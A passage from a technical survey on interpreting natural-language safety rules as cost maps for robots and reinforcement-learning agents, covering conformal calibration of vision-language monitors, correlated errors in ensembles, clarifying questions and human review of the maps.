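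A 90% guarantee over all states has the same weakness as accuracy, because when hazards are rare, an interpreter can meet it mostly by being right about the safe states. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore compute one cutoff from unsafe examples and another from safe ones. Their monitor uses a vision-language model to judge whether a car's planned path, drawn on a camera image, is safe. They tested two models on 15,321 simulated frames, 2,489 of which led to a collision, aiming to flag 90% of the unsafe ones.

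| Version | Unsafe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Calibrated, one correction for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Calibrated, separate corrections | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |
| The same, using the model's own probabilities | 99.2% / 99.6% | 95.6% / 99.0% |

Calibration removed nearly all the misses, but about three in four alarms were false. As the last row shows, calibration can lower the cutoff enough to catch the hazards, but it cannot make a model better at telling hazards from safe scenes. The versions in the rows above did better because they used a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, which held more information about danger than its stated probabilities did. The experiment tested only the rule "do not collide". Marques and colleagues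 suggest extending the monitor to violations such as failing to yield, but note that reliable labels for those are hard to obtain.

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses text more directly. It compares the embedding of each map cell's image with the embeddings of object names, keeps every name that is close enough, and applies the largest of their safety distances. In 2,195 simulated searches through homes, an episode ended as soon as the robot entered an object's safety zone.

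| Safety distance around an obstacle | Found all targets | Entered a safety zone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the obstacle itself | 11.3% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| That of the likeliest name | 18.4% | 13.1% | 68.5% |
| The largest in CoSMO's set | 13.8% | 9.8% | 76.4% |
| The largest for any object | 8.7% | 8.9% | 82.4% |

CoSMO had 3.3 fewer violations per 100 episodes than trusting the most likely name, but also 4.6 fewer successes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that the wider zones block doorways and corridors in compact homes. In a more open home, violations fell by 40% and success by only half a percentage point. Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot moved in a 70-by-25-metre field, so its caution mostly lengthened the route.

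CoSMO can also err in the opposite direction. If no known name is close enough to a cell, the set is empty and CoSMO adds no extra distance around the cell. It is therefore least cautious around the least familiar objects, which Inverse Reward Design would avoid.

None of these three systems trains a policy on costs from a free-form rule, but two others come closer to parts of that task. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. *ShieldVLA* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model's noisy judgements against outcomes to produce a cost for each step.

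### When every interpreter is confidently wrong

All these methods respond to uncertainty, so they don't correct an error the interpreter is confident about. If ten interpreters all read "lava" as "water" and give the lava tile a 0.01 chance of being forbidden, the expected cost and the worst-case cost are both 0.01. A conformal set will usually contain only the wrong reading, so the agent doesn't ask for clarification. With a coverage target of 90%, such errors can occur in a tenth of all cases without violating the guarantee.

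Ren and colleagues saw this kind of failure in an ensemble they used for comparison, which asked the same language model each question 20 times with varied examples and used each option's share of the votes as its probability. In some scenarios, all 20 answers were wrong, so the correct option had a probability of zero and no amount of extra caution could recover it. *SIL* (2025) similarly samples several readings of a command and treats their spread as uncertainty, but the readings can agree and still be wrong.

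An ensemble therefore needs members that make different mistakes. Retraining one model from a new random seed, a common way to build an ensemble, adds little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges differing only in their seed had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while different models in the same collection averaged 0.24. Models from different developers can share errors too, but how much they do depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models correlated at 0.77 on average, while correlations on the everyday calculations in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

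*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) suggests choosing models by how readily they commit to a verdict. Using a second model from another family did not reduce the number of shared errors, but pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one helped. Accuracy rose by 10 points for the pairing whose errors overlapped least and by 3 points for the one whose errors overlapped most. These results come from only six set-ups, so the pattern may not hold generally.

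How the designer combines the members matters as much as which models they are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A worst-case cost would keep a warning from a single model that a majority vote would discard. If hazards followed the same pattern, a worst case over all 15 would miss very few of them, but the agent would also have to obey every false alarm from any model.

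### Doubts that close every route

Avoiding every tile that any interpreter flags can leave the agent without a route. In the earlier example, a single interpreter that flagged 2% of harmless tiles blocked all five separate clear routes of 20 tiles only 0.4% of the time. Ten such interpreters with independent errors together flag 18% of harmless tiles. Under a worst-case cost, they block all five routes about 92% of the time, and the agent gives up. Requiring at least three interpreters to flag a tile reduces the share of harmless tiles avoided to about 0.1%. This rule still catches the lava tile from the start of this section, but it misses a hazard that only one interpreter flags.

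The same choice arises when the environment supplies the costs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four learned estimates of future cost, which makes the agent cautious wherever the estimates disagree. The simulated robot with the largest prediction errors also behaved most conservatively.

An agent can ask whether a blocked route is safe, but it needs to ask only if the answer would change its plan. On the small grid with a budget of zero, an agent that respects a 0.3 chance of lava must take the long route, for a return of 2. If it asks first, there is a 70% chance it will learn that the tile is harmless and get a return of 6, so it can expect 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The answer is worth up to 2.8 points in the first episode and remains useful in later ones. If the long route also returned 6, the answer would be worth nothing.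 *MIGU* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot arm, weighing the value of acting on the most likely reading against the value of asking one yes-or-no question.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, apply the idea to obstacles. Their drone searches for the best path under each assumption about which doubtful objects it can pass. It then asks only about objects that affect the choice of path, in the order that minimizes the expected cost of asking. In one example, it asked about a fire and some smoke, put off a question about a net, and ignored a box that was on none of the candidate paths. In flight tests with three commands, the drone succeeded every time and asked an average of 1.3 questions. It also succeeded every time when it asked about every doubt, but it then averaged 2.7 questions. When it never asked, it succeeded with only one command.

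This saving depends on the interpreter being uncertain where it makes mistakes. An agent that asks only about the best routes also never checks for hazards that the interpreter confidently missed on the chosen route.

### Calibrating where the trained policy goes

Coverage, like recall, depends on which states the policy visits, so training can invalidate the guarantee. If an interpreter is always wrong beside the key and always right elsewhere, its coverage falls from 95% to 50% when the share of time the agent spends beside the key rises from 5% to 50%. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) argues that a learned simulator's calibration likewise holds only for the states that a particular policy visits.

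One remedy is to add a safety margin after each update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the distance a robot keeps from others in proportion to how much its policy has changed, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar correction. This suits small updates, but the change from a random walker to a trained agent is so large that the margin could block every route. Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that the new policy is likely to meet, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate when observations contain many numbers.

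CoSMO instead keeps adjusting its cutoff while the robot moves. It maintains a working error rate α, which it updates by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.05\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t),$$

where err is 1 if the sets missed the right label for any nearby cell and 0 otherwise. A lower α makes the sets larger. Each miss lowers α by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so one miss balances nine successes, and the long-run miss rate approaches the 10% target whatever the policy does. In 30 trials on a real four-legged robot, the likeliest name was right 58% of the time, while the sets contained the right name 91% of the time.

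The update happens only after a miss, which is acceptable in a simulator but may be too late on a physical robot. It also needs correct labels throughout the run, supplied by a person or a larger model. When an object detector replaced the perfect labels in simulation, the share of episodes with a violation rose only from 9.8% to 10.5%. But identifying an object is easier than deciding what a sentence forbids. If the larger model misinterprets the rule in the same way as the interpreter, the update will count every missed hazard as a success.

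## Having people inspect and correct cost maps

An agent that asks for help only when its interpreter is uncertain never asks about mistakes the interpreter makes with high confidence. A person who inspects the interpreter's output can find those mistakes, but only if the output is readable and there isn't too much of it.

### The reading, the map and the program

A reviewer can check the interpreter's reading of the rule, its map of a scene, and its program, if there is one. The reading specifies which object the rule names, under what condition, and how often the rule allows it. The map shows which cells or regions the interpreter marked in that scene, and the program is the code that does the marking in every scene.

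| Checked | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | lava taken for water, "before" taken for "after", a ban taken for a limit of five visits | a correct reading applied to the wrong cells |
| Map | marks in the wrong place, gaps, margins that are too wide | a wrong budget, errors in other scenes or after other events |
| Program | a wrong distance or a forgotten kind of object, in any scene | objects that the sensors or the object detector missed |

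Checking how the interpreter reads each rule takes far less time than checking the views it produces. HazardWorld's grid test has 197 unseen rules and 5,000 maps, so there are 197 readings to check, and correcting one misreading fixes about 25 maps on average. If the agent uses all 200 steps on each map, the interpreter produces a million views of 49 cells each. At an assumed 20 seconds per check, checking all the readings takes just over an hour, checking one view from each map takes 28 hours, and checking every view takes about 5,600 hours.

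POLCO's grid interpreter converts the sentence directly into a map, so it produces no written interpretation that a person could check. A reviewer could still work out its interpretation of each rule by running the rule on a fixed test view with one cell each of lava, water and grass, and looking at which cells it marks. For rules that depend on history, the reviewer would need to repeat the test on the same view after the agent had touched each kind of cell. The robot version is easier to check because its interpreter outputs the name of the forbidden object.

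Yang and colleagues had a person review the text of their rules, but not the interpreter's readings of them. A student removed texts that were off-topic or didn't clearly describe what to avoid, such as "asdf", but kept the ambiguous rule about water becoming risky. Building the whole benchmark cost about $1,500, so paying someone to check 197 readings would add little to the cost.

### Correcting a robot after watching it

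A person can also respond to what the robot does instead of inspecting the map. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) let a person correct a robot arm in words while it works. A neural network takes the sentence, an overhead picture of the table and the arm's position, and outputs a cost map. The planner adds this map to its existing costs before changing course. For an instruction to stay away from an object, the cost is highest at the object's centre and falls with distance.

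On tasks where the planner had always got stuck, one correction led to success in 81% of cases, and a second raised this to 93%. These figures measure whether a correction works once somebody knows the robot has failed. People can easily notice when an arm stops short of its goal, but if it passes too close to a glass on its way to the goal, it looks successful to anyone who isn't thinking about the glass.

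The network also failed in ways that a displayed map might have revealed. On a real robot, it handled only 4 of 10 unfamiliar objects, and the objects it failed on included a candle and a screwdriver. When a scene had two objects of the same type, it drew a path to each. Most failed corrections came from a break in the marked path or a few wrong pixels along it. A reviewer would probably notice the break but could easily miss the pixels.

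*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also starts from behaviour. The robot acts, the person describes what was wrong, and a language model edits the list of features that the robot takes into account. When told not to spill coffee on a laptop, the system adds the laptop to the list, broadens it to all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl because it judges that feature irrelevant. Broadening can protect things nobody has mentioned, such as a phone, but if the bowl did matter, removing its feature leaves it unprotected. The person would have to see the edited list to know this. The method relies on the person noticing that the robot did something wrong, and the robot's behaviour won't show that a hazard is missing from the list if the robot happened to avoid it this time.

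### Naming a hazard that the robot did not know of

Some hazards have no height, so a robot's obstacle map can't distinguish them from clear floor. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person point out such hazards during a run, for example a coffee spill or an expensive rug. An object detector that accepts free text draws boxes around the named thing in the camera image. The robot uses its depth camera to project the boxes onto the floor and adds them to the forbidden region:

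$$\hat F_{t+1} = \hat F_t \cup B_t ,$$

where F̂ is the forbidden region and B is the area under the new boxes. A safety controller then overrides the robot's planner whenever the robot is about to reach a state from which it could not avoid that region.

In two simulated homes and one test with a real robot, this was the only one of the compared methods to respect both the physical obstacles and the spoken rule. But its map depended heavily on how the person worded the rule. When the person named the floor mat and weights in a home gym, the marked area was 0.83 times the size of the true one, so at least 17% of the forbidden area was unmarked. When the person called the same place an "exercise station", the marked area was 4.04 times the size of the true one and covered most of the room.

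Santos and colleagues describe no display on which the speaker could see either map. Even a speaker who saw the second map could not shrink the region, because the formula only adds to it. A person can therefore correct a missed hazard but not a false alarm. The correction also has to come early. Updating the controller took about 3 seconds in one test, and a robot that received the rule 12 seconds into its run could not avoid the mat completely.

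In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) combined this way of finding hazards with their own safety controller and retested it on rules such as avoiding rugs or a swimming pool. The robot respected the rule in 70% of 20 runs, and in 45% it ran out of time because the marked region was too large. The detector therefore marked too little in some runs and too much in others. Their own system, which traces each object's outline instead of drawing a box around it, respected the rule in 100% of runs and ran out of time in 5%.

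Feng and colleagues' system also uses a language model, GPT-4o, to turn each sentence into a short record that a person could check. The record gives the rule type, the object, the distance to keep and two speed limits. In 60 attempts, GPT-4o produced a correct record 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other 8 times, so it never silently misread a rule. But the attempts repeated only 12 sentences, and if each sentence counts as one independent test, the true misreading rate could still be as high as 22%.

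### Reading the program that draws the map

In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes Python code that marks a three-dimensional map for a robot arm. If the instruction is to open the top drawer and watch out for a vase, the code calls an object detector to find the handle and the vase, then assigns high values at the handle and low values around the vase. A planner looks for a path through the highest values and replans five times a second.

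Each map has 100 × 100 × 100 cells, too many to check one by one. A picture of the map shows roughly where the high-cost and low-cost regions are, but one region can hide another. The code is shorter, and it stays the same throughout a subtask, while the map changes whenever the vase moves. Someone who can read Python could therefore check the code once and see whether it mentions the vase.

On a real-world task of moving while avoiding an obstacle, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, and in 8 of 10 when the experimenters disturbed the scene. Across five everyday tasks, it succeeded in 88% of attempts without disturbances and 70% with them. Most of the errors on the real robot came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how objects initially lay and had trouble recognizing parts of objects. Reading the code would not have revealed these errors, because a program that correctly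 queries the detector for the vase still leaves it unmarked if the detector doesn't find it.

A robot arm can enter a hazardous region even when the map marks it correctly. VoxPoser's planner gives the attraction of the goal twice the weight of the avoidance map, so marking a region makes the arm less likely to enter it but doesn't rule it out. A reviewer who approves the map therefore still has to check the path.

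### Policies that leave out a requested prohibition

*Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a study of warehouse robots, gives the most detailed count of the errors a reviewer would have to catch. The researchers use a language model to turn an operator's command into a structured list, which they call a policy, of destinations, forbidden zones, zone costs and conditions. Software checks the list for contradictions and invalid values, then writes the zones into the robot's cost map. The researchers tested four small models on 150 commands and compared each accepted list with the intended one. The last two columns can overlap with other kinds of error.

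| Model | Accepted lists | Wrong | Omit a requested prohibition | Add an unrequested constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 127 | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 132 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 148 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 145 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The weakest model produced 20 wrong lists and the strongest produced 3, mainly because the stronger models added fewer unrequested constraints. The number of omitted prohibitions hardly changed, though the counts are too small to establish a trend.

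The strongest model's omission shows why such errors are hard to see. The command required the robot to pass through Zone B, keep out of Zone C, treat Zone A as costly and stay 2 metres from people. The model's list left out only the ban on Zone C. Each entry was correct, so a reviewer who read only the list would find nothing wrong. The automatic checks accepted the list for the same reason. They also failed to detect some contradictory commands, because the model had dropped one of two conflicting requirements and the rest were consistent.

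Chae and colleagues suggest showing the operator the command next to the proposed list and asking them to confirm critical changes, but have not tested either idea. The comparison would also help operators catch misread numbers, such as a zone cost of 40 that a model turned into a ban lasting 40 minutes.

Someone inspecting a finished cost map may not notice that a prohibition is missing. Chae and colleagues' robot has separate cost layers for sensed obstacles, forbidden zones, zone costs and the areas around people, but the finished map keeps only the highest value at each place. Suppose the ban on Zone C is missing, but a stack of pallets fills the entrance when the operator checks the map. The sensors mark the entrance as blocked, so the zone appears closed until someone moves the pallets. Displaying each layer separately would let the operator see that the ban is missing. *NORM-Nav* (2026)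 already builds its map from four layers, for physical obstacles, the kinds of object the robot may cross, the side on which to pass them, and speed.

### How well reviewers catch errors

None of the experiments by Santos, Sharma, Feng or Chae and their colleagues measured how many map errors a reviewer catches, how long a review takes, or whether omissions are harder to find than wrong marks. The closest evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues' 81% figure is for repairing a failure that was already known. In Wen and colleagues' relabelling, described earlier, people judged violations in text and disagreed with about one official label in ten.

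Missed hazards are plausibly harder for a reviewer to find than false alarms, because there is no mark on the map to question. If so, review will increase the share of errors that are misses. In the earlier table of 100 states, the interpreter missed 2 hazards and raised 4 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the false alarms but only half of the misses. On average, 1 miss and 0.4 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 67% to 96%, while recall rises only from 80% to 90%. The map has far fewer errors, but misses now make up 71% of them, up from a third.

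A study could measure the real catch rates by using scenes where the right answer is known beforehand. Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) prepared such scenes in *NavPatch* to test an automatic reviewer. The reviewer, a vision-language model, checks the robot's camera image every five seconds and proposes changes to the cost map. It can add a missing obstacle such as a cable on the floor, remove a false one such as a curtain the robot may push through, or widen the area around a traffic cone. The researchers recorded the positions of 17 objects and the change each one needed, so they could count both the objects the reviewer overlooked and the changes it got wrong.

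The robot reached its goal in 86% of 50 trials when the system waited for evidence from several frames, compared with 70% when it acted on single observations. Waiting also lowered the rate of false changes, but only from 68.4% to 40.7%. An automatic reviewer can therefore improve navigation while still writing many errors into the map. More frames do not help when the model misjudges an object every time.

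### Making a missing mark visible

A reviewer is more likely to notice an omission if the display shows it explicitly. Next to the forbidden objects, the display can list every object the interpreter treats as permitted, as in "forbidden: water; permitted: lava, grass". A HazardWorld grid has only three kinds of hazard, so checking all 197 rules takes 591 short judgements. In a warehouse, the display could put each clause of the command beside the entry that carries it out, leaving a blank beside the clause about Zone C. An object the detector missed will appear in neither list, so the reviewer also needs the camera image.

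People may also approve a map because it looks plausible. To avoid this, reviewers can mark the forbidden places on a blank picture before seeing the interpreter's map, and then compare the two. This takes longer, but keeps the map from influencing their marks. Another check is to deliberately delete some correct marks and count how many deletions the reviewer reports. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted omissions, the catch rate is 60%. If the same reviewer also finds 6 real omissions, there were probably about 10, so about 4 remain. This estimate assumes that real omissions are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be too optimistic.

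A reviewer who can't judge a single map may find it easier to judge how the map changes when the instructions change. *RECAST* (2026) shows how much one sentence can alter the map for a robot on a pavement at night. If the robot is allowed to step onto the grass when the pavement is blocked, the grass becomes available and the robot turns across it. When the grass is banned and a person is blocking the pavement, the system rejects every route and the robot stops. Comparing the two maps before the run would show whoever wrote the ban that it can leave the robot with nowhere to go.

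A cost map can be right in one scene and wrong in the next, and nobody can review every scene. But the trained policy spends most of its time in a small fraction of them. A designer can run the policy, rank the states by how often it visits them, and show the reviewer the most frequent ones, each with a picture and its predicted cost. On the small lava grid with the missed tile, a state near the top of the list would show the agent standing on lava with a predicted cost of zero. This ranking could still miss rare but serious violations, so the list should also include some seldom-visited states.

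The robots in this section plan while they move, so a corrected map can change their route within seconds. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has learned from the wrong costs and usually needs retraining. The new policy may cross another missed hazard, so the review has to be repeated. In the earlier example, where each of 20 shortcuts has an independent 2% chance of being missed, grids with at least one open shortcut have 1.2 on average, and one or two rounds would usually close them all. If the interpreter has read "lava" as "water", all 20 are open. Correcting that reading would close them all in one round of training, instead of the 20 rounds needed to correct one tile at a time.
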